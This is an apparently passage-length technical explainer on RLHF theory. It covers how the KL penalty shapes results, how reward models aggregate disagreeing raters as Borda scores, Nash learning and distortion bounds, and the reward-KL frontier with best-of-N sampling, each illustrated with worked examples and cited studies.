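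Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over three sets of competition problems:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a forward penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the penalty raised the reward during training but lowered both test scores, so the penalty did more than limit learning. SAGE's advantage over the forward penalty is clearer with one attempt and negligible with 256. A keyword search, which is a crude way to detect a style of reasoning, found proof by contradiction in 3.3% of SAGE's correct solutions on one problem set, compared with 0.8% for ordinary GRPO. With a stronger starting model, SAGE solved 77.4% of problems within 64 attempts, which was more than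 GRPO's 77.1% but less than the 77.8% the model solved before reinforcement learning.

A model's pass@k can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most RLVR updates go to problems the model can already solve, and that further training on these problems can't expand what it solves but still concentrates probability on the solutions it samples most. The resulting losses can hide gains on problems the model couldn't solve before.

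## Whose preferences win when raters disagree

The formulas so far treat the reward as if it came from one person. Real comparisons come from many people who want different things, and a Bradley-Terry fit combines their conflicting preferences into one number per response. This is a voting rule, and the KL anchor affects how well it serves the raters.

### The average win rate

Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose that both responses in each comparison come independently from a pool with distribution $\mu$. With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every response, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when, for each $y$,

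$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the response's average win rate against the pool, which voting theorists call its *Borda score*. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so the fitted rewards rank responses in the order of their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF.

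*The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that without a KL penalty, only the order of the utilities matters, so the objective always gives the Borda winner. With the penalty, the responses with the highest Borda scores gain the most relative to the reference model.

Borda scores favor compromises. Suppose someone asks for advice and the model can give a frank, a balanced or an evasive answer. 55% of raters rank them in that order. The other 45% rank the balanced answer first, the evasive one second and the frank one last. The frank answer is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it wins every head-to-head vote, here by 55 to 45. But the balanced answer has an average win rate of 72.5% against the other two, compared with 55% for the frank answer, so RLHF picks the balanced answer, which nobody ranks last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason why some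 models feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, although explicit safety training also pushes models that way.

The Borda result assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model shares parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank response A below response B even when every rater prefers A.

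### Majorities that go in circles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a question allows a brief, a detailed or a funny answer, and raters fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | brief | detailed | funny |
| 35% | detailed | funny | brief |
| 25% | funny | brief | detailed |

Brief beats detailed with 65% of the vote, detailed beats funny with 75%, and funny beats brief with 60%. Each rater is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. If the pool contains the three answers equally often, their average win rates against the other two are 52.5% for brief, 55% for detailed and 42.5% for funny. Unanchored RLHF therefore always gives the detailed answer, although 65% of raters prefer the brief one.

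*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced, instead looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins when a rater prefers that player's response. Without an anchor, the equilibrium is what voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. In the example, the lottery gives the brief answer 50% of the time, the detailed one 20% and the funny one 30%. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and those margins are 50, 20 and 30 points respectively. The detailed answer, which is the Borda winner, gets the lowest probability.

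The Borda winner also depends on which other answers are in the pool. If someone adds a paraphrase of the detailed answer, and raters treat the two versions alike, the brief answer is compared twice as often with an answer it usually beats. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie, the brief answer's score rises to 55%, above the detailed answer's 52.5%, so RLHF now picks the brief answer. The maximal lottery still gives the detailed answer 20% across both versions. This matters in practice because language models produce near-duplicates all the time. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the lottery is immune only to exact duplicates, and that approximate ones can change it no matter how close they are.

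### The anchored game

Nash learning in practice also uses a KL penalty. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, write the game as

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\; P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$ is the chance that a rater prefers a response from $\pi_1$ to one from $\pi_2$. Each player pays for its own divergence. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, and that policy satisfies

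$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi)}{\beta}\right)$$

The Nash policy is a tilted distribution whose reward is the response's win rate against the policy itself. The target of IPO, the variant of DPO that uses win rates as rewards, differs only in measuring the win rate against a fixed pool. Without an anchor, IPO picks the Borda winner, as RLHF does.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the equilibrium multiplies or divides each reference probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, because win rates lie between 0 and 1.

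With a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the policies in the example are:

| Policy | Brief | Detailed | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored RLHF, β = 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Anchored RLHF, β = 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Anchored game, β = 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Anchored game, β = 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |

A given $\beta$ anchors the game more tightly than it anchors RLHF, because a small gap in win rate corresponds to a gap in Bradley-Terry reward about four times as large. As $\beta$ falls, RLHF approaches a single answer, while the game approaches the lottery. If the reference model already matched the lottery, RLHF would move away from it, but the game's equilibrium would stay there at every $\beta$, because each response in the lottery would win exactly half the time against it.

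Even so, Nash learning does not generally prevent preference collapse. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer coffee, 40% prefer tea, and the reference model is evenly split. The anchored game gives coffee 73% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.01$. The lottery mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but when there is a Condorcet winner, only the anchor gives other responses any probability.

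### How much average utility a method can lose

To say which rule is better, one needs a standard. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use average utility. They assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $s$. Users differ in their utilities but share the same $s$. A method's *distortion* is

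$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method produces}}$$

so 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the method can lose half of what was achievable. The maximum also runs over reference models and KL limits. Without an anchor, the KL limit is so loose that it has no effect.

Some loss is unavoidable if each user contributes only one comparison. At $s=4.6$, a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while 81% get 0.1 from each of the others and nothing from the special one. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, yet it wins only about half of its comparisons. This is because the logistic curve flattens, so a user who cares ten times as much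 moves the win rate only about four times as much. If the shares are adjusted slightly so that every pair splits exactly 50–50, the data can't identify the special response, and with many responses no method can do much better than guessing.

Making the lukewarm preferences ever weaker gives Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for every method:

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

$D(s)$ approaches 1 as $s$ falls to zero and grows like $s/2$ when $s$ is large, so the guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent. This happens because raters reveal that two responses are close in value by wavering between them. If a rater is perfectly consistent, we learn only which response is better.

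| Method | Distortion without an anchor | Distortion under a KL limit | Unanchored value at s = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(s)$ | $D(s)$ | 2.3 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about $s$ (for large $s$) and $D(s)^2$ | can grow exponentially in $s$ | between 3.1 and 5.5 |

Nash learning reaches the lower bound for every reference model and every KL limit, and the proof is short. Let $U$ be average utility. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and the line from its midpoint to its value at $s$ has slope $\ell=(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12)/s$. For any two responses this gives

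$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\; s\left(\tfrac14\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\right)$$

The Nash policy $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility, $\pi_U$. So the right side, averaged over responses from $\pi_N$ and $\pi_U$, can't be negative, and

$$\frac{U(\pi_U)}{U(\pi_N)}\le\frac{1/4}{\ell}=D(s)$$

For unanchored RLHF, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, because the fit compares the Borda winner and the best response only through their results against the pool. Using the inequality twice produces the square.

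The Nash proof works for any closed, convex set of allowed policies, including one defined by a limit on chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Because limits and penalties are equivalent, the proof also applies to a KL penalty, if the resulting policy is compared with policies that are no further from the reference model than it is.

### A choice between two misranked responses

The exponential result for RLHF comes from an example with three kinds of response, which one can call common, fallback and niche. With $s=10$, the numbers are:

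| | Common | Fallback | Niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to a minority of 0.045% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to everyone else | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.9995 | 0.100 | 0.00045 |
| Wins against the common response | – | 0.035% | 0.050% |

Nearly everyone loves the common response, so it beats both of the others almost every time. The niche response loses to it slightly less often than the fallback does, because its few fans choose it reliably. If practically all comparisons involve the common response, the reward model learns mainly from those and scores the niche response 0.35 higher than the fallback, even though 73% of raters would choose the fallback in a direct vote between the two. One set of rewards cannot fit all three pairs, so the fit is less accurate on the pair that raters seldom compare.

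Without an anchor, this error is harmless. The common response has both the highest reward and the highest average utility, so maximizing reward alone selects the right response.

Now suppose the reference model gives the fallback and the niche response half the time each and almost never gives the common one, and the KL limit is 1 nat. Always giving the fallback, or always giving the niche response, takes 0.69 nats, which is within the limit. A policy that often gives the common response exceeds it. That leaves the fallback and the niche response, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order, so RLHF produces a policy that gives the niche one. Its average utility is 0.00045, against 0.100 for the fallback, a ratio of 220. Even the untrained reference model has an average utility about 110 times higher. For general $s$, Gölz and colleagues set the minority's share to $10/(10+e^{s})$ and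 the fallback's utility to the majority to $1/s$, which gives a ratio of $e^{s}/(10s)$.

So the anchor does harm by changing which part of the ranking matters. The plain objective needs only the top of the ranking to be right, while the anchored objective also depends on the order and spacing of responses further down, where the comparisons may contain little information. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) describes the same mismatch in Borda, which compares the policies within the KL limit mostly with responses the reference model rarely gives, and seldom with each other. Nash learning avoids this because its opponent must also stay within the KL limit.

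### How extreme the example has to be

For the reward model to misrank the pair at $s=10$, the common response has to appear more than about 3,100 times as often in the comparisons as either of the others. The reference model must also give it next to no probability. Its reward is 7.6 above the niche response's, so RLHF will spend part of the KL limit on it if there is any realistic way to do so. Solving the example for different reference probabilities gives:

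| Reference probability of the common response | Average utility under RLHF | Highest possible within 1 nat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.126 | 0.154 | 1.2 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.030 | 0.107 | 3.6 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 0.0018 | 0.101 | 55 |
| → 0 | 0.00045 | 0.100 | 220 |

The loss is small if the reference model gives that kind of response once in a million attempts. An exact wording can easily have a probability of $10^{-100}$, but the example is about what people value in a response, which many wordings usually share. It is hard to think of a kind of response that makes up much of a preference dataset but that a competent reference model would give less than once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The exponential bound is therefore correct as a worst case but does not predict ordinary training runs well.

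Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model. In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues largely settled this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows like $sB$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions are the same, distortion is at most a constant times $s$, which matches the best possible growth rate. In their summary for lay readers, they describe the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

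This suggests drawing the comparisons from the reference model or something close to it. A developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' responses has more reason to worry about a mismatch. Nash learning keeps an advantage in the worst case even without a mismatch, because Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about $s$ for RLHF still applies, and that is roughly twice $D(s)$ when $s$ is large.

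The Borda result also requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from one pool. Otherwise, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even without an anchor. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses in which raters mostly compare neighbors. At each step, the third of users who are best off lose all their utility, and the other two thirds gain a little. At $s=5$, the first step lowers average utility from 0.333 to 0.325, yet the new response wins 50.9% of comparisons with the old one. The reward model therefore scores each response above the one before it, while average utility falls toward zero along the chain.

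### What Nash learning costs

Once the reward is known, one can write down the tilted distribution for RLHF directly. In the equation for the anchored game's equilibrium, the policy appears on both sides. One could try to solve it by putting the current policy into the right side, computing a new policy and repeating. In the cycle of brief, detailed and funny answers, this converges at $\beta=0.1$ if it starts near the equilibrium, but at $\beta=0.01$ it overshoots and keeps switching from one answer to another. Practical methods therefore train the policy gradually against opponents drawn from its earlier versions, as Halpern and colleagues describe. This means generating responses from both the policy and its opponents and judging them in pairs, with a target that moves during training.

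Nash learning also needs accurate win rates for the pairs that matter. It does well in the exponential example because it uses the fact that the fallback beats the niche response. But if the common response is 3,100 times as frequent as either of them, raters compare those two only about once in five million comparisons. Accordingly, the error term in Gölz and colleagues' finite-data guarantee grows as the rarest response becomes rarer. With a realistic amount of data, a preference model would have to estimate the win rate from similar pairs, and its estimate could be as wrong as the reward model's.

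### Averages and minorities

Nash learning can leave a minority worse off than RLHF does. In the example with frank, balanced and evasive answers, unanchored Nash learning always gives the frank answer, which 45% of raters like least, while RLHF gives the balanced one. If the majority values the frank answer at 1, the balanced one at 0.9 and the evasive one at 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9, the frank answer has an average utility of 0.55 and the balanced answer 0.945. RLHF therefore does better on average for this population, even though Nash learning has the better worst case across populations.

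The outcome changes if raters are less consistent. At $s=10$, members of the majority often pick the balanced answer because they hardly care which one they get. The frank answer's win rate against it falls from 55% to 40%, and Nash learning also chooses the balanced answer. The weight given to a minority's strong feelings therefore depends on how inconsistently the majority chooses.

Average utility may be the wrong standard anyway. It scores a response worth 2 to everyone the same as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, while a more egalitarian standard would rank the first higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person isn't enough to apply such a standard, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same votes as one split evenly into opposing camps. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions.

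Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep average utility but apply it to each group separately. They point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not subgroups. If half the users value only one response and half value only another, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that knows which group a user belongs to can reach 1. Their method, GLHF, learns one policy that depends on group membership. With enough data, its distortion is at most $D(s)$ in every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit lets the policy always give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

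Halpern and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. GLHF requires developers to name the groups in advance and know each user's membership, and it needs more data as the smallest group shrinks. They also warn that tailoring responses to individual users can narrow the information those users see and reinforce their existing views.

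All of these guarantees compare a policy with the best one within the same KL limit, so they don't measure how much users lose because the anchor rules out better policies. In the exponential example, a policy that always gives the fallback has almost no distortion, although the common response would be worth ten times as much to the average user. GLHF uses the same reference model and limit for every group, so a group whose favorite response the reference model rarely gives can have a distortion near 1 and still get very little of what it wants.

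## How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

A limit on KL divergence limits reward under any training algorithm. The *reward-KL frontier* is the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each divergence from the reference model. The tilted distribution always lies on this frontier, and lowering β traces out all of it.

### The frontier in the three-response example

For responses A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the frontier passes through these points. The last column uses a bound derived below.

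| β | KL, nats | Expected reward | Gain over the reference model | Square-root bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 4.22 | 2.94 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| → 0 | 4.61 | 3.00 | 1.89 | 1.91 |

The first 0.92 nats of KL divergence add 0.72 points of reward, and the next 3.30 nats add only 1.10. The slope of the frontier at any point is the β that produces that point, so at 0.92 nats, reward rises at a rate of 0.5 points per nat. Beyond 4.61 nats, further divergence adds no reward.

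### The square-root bound

In experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI, reward had grown roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that a square root is an upper limit if the rewards of the reference model's responses are *sub-Gaussian*. This means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, if $\mu$ is the average reward under the reference model, there is a $\sigma$ such that for every $t$

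$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big]\le\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The bound follows in a few lines from the fact that no policy can score more than $\beta\log Z$ on the anchored objective. For any policy and any positive β,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\beta\log Z\;\le\;\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

so the gain is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Here β is only a free number, and the limit is tightest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where the two terms are equal. This gives

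$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Doubling a reward gain that is already at this limit takes four times the KL divergence. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the policy was found.

$\sigma$ can be larger than the standard deviation of the reward. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.34, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the condition is about 0.63, because the rare response C has a reward far above the average. With $\sigma = 0.63$, the bound is about 50% above the frontier at 0.12 nats and touches it near β = 0.22.

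Rewards with heavier upper tails allow a larger gain for the same KL divergence. If the reference model's rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 3.2 nats allows the average reward to rise by up to 5, compared with 2.5 for normally distributed rewards with the same standard deviation. A reference model that occasionally produces excellent responses therefore leaves more room for improvement than one whose responses are consistently decent, even if their average rewards are equal.

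### An exact formula for the gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, replace the bound with an equality. They start from the same line as DPO, in which a response's reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Averaging this over responses from $\pi^*$, and then over responses from the reference model, gives

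$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

and subtracting removes $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.92 and 0.53, and the gain is half their sum, or 0.72. The formula needs no assumption about the distribution of rewards.

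It does need the tilted distribution, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get around this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

The second quantity is the factor by which tilting multiplies a response's probability. In the example with β = 1, this factor is 0.82 for A, 2.2 for B and 6.1 for C. Both quantities depend only on the reference model and the reward, so samples from the reference model are enough to estimate the gain.

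### Does the exact formula refute the square root?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their formula "disproves the previously believed scaling" with the square root of KL. Normally distributed rewards are a simple test of this claim. If the reward has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference model, tilting shifts the mean to $\mu+\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread alone. Each of the two KL divergences is then $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, and the exact formula gives a gain of

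$$\beta\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}=\sigma\sqrt{2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

So the formula reproduces the square-root law with the same constant. The Jeffreys divergence seems to imply a different scaling only because β and the reverse divergence also change along the frontier. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also proves that, for Gaussian rewards and with enough preference data, policies can get arbitrarily close to the square-root limit as the allowed KL divergence grows.

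At small divergences, the square root is a good approximation for almost any reward, with $\sigma$ as the reward's standard deviation. Under the exact formula, the frontier's shape at larger divergences depends on the reward distribution. It goes flat in the three-response example and ends up close to a sloped straight line with exponential rewards.

### Estimating the frontier before training

To estimate a point on the frontier, one draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores them, and gives each the weight

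$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. The estimated divergence is $\log n$ minus the entropy of the weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the divergence in an equivalent form. Repeating the calculation for many values of β and averaging over prompts gives the whole curve without any training.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) study this estimate of the divergence in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. It can never exceed $\log n$, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples, so it is too low whenever the true divergence is larger. On average, it overestimates the divergence by at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, and their numerical search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15.

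Their second theorem implies that, on average, the estimated curve can't lie above the true frontier. Soft best-of-N is a policy that draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns one of them at random, using the weights $w_i$ as probabilities. Its expected reward equals the average of the estimated reward, and Phan and colleagues prove that its divergence from the reference model is no larger than the average of the estimated divergence. A real policy therefore does at least as well as the estimates do on average. This fits what Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw when they varied $n$. With 10 or 100 samples, the curve was too low and stopped too early, while the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 nearly coincided over most of the range.

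### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It changes no weights and has no β, but people have long used it as a benchmark for RLHF, partly because its KL divergence from the reference model seems to have a simple formula.

To derive the formula, label each response with its quantile $u$, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie and none has appreciable probability by itself, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of $N$ independent draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

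$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for $N=4$, 3.62 for $N=100$ and 8.21 for $N=10{,}000$. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. A policy that always gives the better output is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats from the reference model, and best-of-$N$ cannot exceed that distance however large $N$ becomes. The formula already gives 1.40 nats at $N=10$.

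The formula fails when the $N$ draws are likely to contain repeats. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. For long free-form text, $\delta$ is so small that the error hardly matters, but for short answers the error can be large. Tied rewards cause a similar error. With a pass/fail reward and a reference model that passes 10% of the time, best-of-N with random tie-breaking stays within 2.3 nats of the reference model, however large $N$ is. In such cases the formula overstates the KL divergence, so best-of-N looks less efficient on a reward-KL plot than it is. Beirami and colleagues' alternative estimator uses the reference probability of the selected response and never exceeds the formula.

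### Why best-of-N lies near the frontier

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ by

$$Nu^{N-1}=N\,e^{(N-1)\log u}$$

which is an exponential tilt. Best-of-N is therefore the exact solution of an anchored objective in which the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta=1/(N-1)$. It loses something only to the extent that the real reward isn't a linear function of $\log u$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* identifies the one case with no loss at all, which is a reward with a fixed ceiling below which the probability of lower scores falls off exponentially.

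For other rewards the loss is usually small. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-N gets 91% of the largest gain possible at the same divergence when $N=4$, and 95% when $N=10{,}000$. In the three-response example, best-of-100 reaches a reward of 2.63 at a true divergence of 3.14 nats, where the maximum is 2.67. In pairwise comparisons, best-of-4 beats the reference model 80% of the time, and no policy within the same 0.64 nats can exceed 80.4%.

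General guarantees are weaker than the results in these examples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* covers the case where each token depends only on the recent context and the reward adds up locally. It proves that the per-token divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution goes to zero as outputs get longer. But $N$ has to grow exponentially with length, and the total divergence may not go to zero even when the per-token divergence does. Mroueh's bound covers finite $N$ and bounded rewards, but in the three-response example at β = 0.2 it allows a divergence of more than 30,000 nats between the two policies.

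### How close trained policies come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, the traditional RLHF algorithm) with the estimated frontier on two tasks. In the safety task, Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered prompts from the BeaverTails dataset meant to elicit harmful responses. In the summarization task, the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The researchers drew 10,000 responses per prompt to estimate the frontier, varied $N$ up to 10,000, and tried 13 configurations of each training algorithm on safety and 15 on summarization.

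The table shows the largest gain each method reached within the range of the estimated frontier, which ends at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarization.

| Method | Safety, 7B model | Share of limit | Summarization, 1B model | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
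| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The two best PPO runs on summarization were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. The run they used instead reached 0.187, or 48% of the limit. They report that PPO and GRPO were well below the frontier at every divergence tested.

Best-of-N's 98% and 99% are less impressive than they look, because the frontier is estimated from only 10,000 sampled responses. As β shrinks, the estimated tilted distribution puts all its weight on the best of those responses, which is also what best-of-N returns at $N=10{,}000$. The two must therefore nearly agree there, even if the true frontier is higher. For normally distributed rewards, the true limit at 9.14 nats is 11% above the average best of 10,000. The close match at smaller divergences is better evidence, because 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the frontier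 there. If the true frontier is higher than estimated, PPO and GRPO fall even further short of it.

### What could explain the shortfall

Poor tuning could plausibly explain PPO's shortfall. Its best gains ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across configurations on the safety task, and from 0.01 to 0.21 on summarization, so a wider search might well find a better configuration. GRPO's results on safety all fell between 1.89 and 2.12, even though β varied by a factor of almost seven, so more tuning of the same settings seems unlikely to close a gap of 0.65.

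The runs also had little incentive to keep divergence low. GRPO's best safety run used β = 0.02, so the penalty for its 9.14 nats was 0.18 points of reward, less than a tenth of the gain. The points in the comparison are checkpoints from runs in progress, while the anchored objective depends only on the final policy. Still, an idealized update that multiplied each response's probability by a small power of $e^{r}$ would stay on the frontier throughout training. A policy leaves the frontier when its changes increase divergence without raising reward enough. Gradient ascent produces changes of this kind when it favors the more common of two equally good answers, a tendency Sinha and colleagues described.

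Monteiro Paes and colleagues list per-token KL penalties among the objectives that their theory doesn't cover. Summing the penalty over tokens causes no problem, because the expected sum equals the divergence for the whole response. But an implementation that averages over tokens, or ignores how an early token affects later divergence, optimizes a different objective, and its solution may not lie on this frontier.

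Finally, the network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. Best-of-N samples up to 10,000 responses to each prompt and uses a reward model to pick the best. A trained policy gets only one attempt and must use the same weights for every prompt. Fine-tuning the same network to imitate best-of-N's outputs could separate this explanation from the others. If the imitation came close to the frontier, the reinforcement learning would be the cause of the gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that training algorithms need to improve, which may be right, but their experiments don't rule out a limit of the network.

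Most other comparisons also suggest that standard training earns less reward than it could at a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which best-of-N had a better trade-off than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tests a method called DAR, which anchors the policy to a mixture of the starting model and the current one. On all three datasets, DAR earned more reward at lower divergence than the usual online methods, so those methods can't have been on the frontier. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise report a better trade-off when DPO adjusts β separately for each preference pair than when it periodically replaces the reference model. However, they measured win rates instead of the training reward,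 so their result concerns a different frontier.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found no such difference. It compares PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each token, and their reward-KL curves were almost the same on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Without an estimate of the frontier, we can't tell whether both algorithms were close to optimal or both were limited by the same problem. The second seems more likely because PPO fell far short on TL;DR in the Apple experiments, although the two studies used different setups.

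### What the divergence leaves out

Beirami and colleagues and Monteiro Paes and colleagues take a small KL divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept its abilities. This is reasonable as a rough guide, but very different changes can produce the same divergence. Suppose a reference model answers half the time in prose and half the time with a bulleted list, and insults the user once in 10,000 responses. A policy that always writes prose but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference, and so does a policy that keeps the mix of formats but insults the user in 11% of responses. The coverage coefficient, which averages the probability ratio without taking its logarithm, is 2 for the first policy and about 130 for the second.

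Averaging KL divergence over prompts can also hide large changes on individual prompts. A policy that matches the reference model on 99 out of 100 prompts and diverges by 100 nats on the last has an average divergence of 1 nat.

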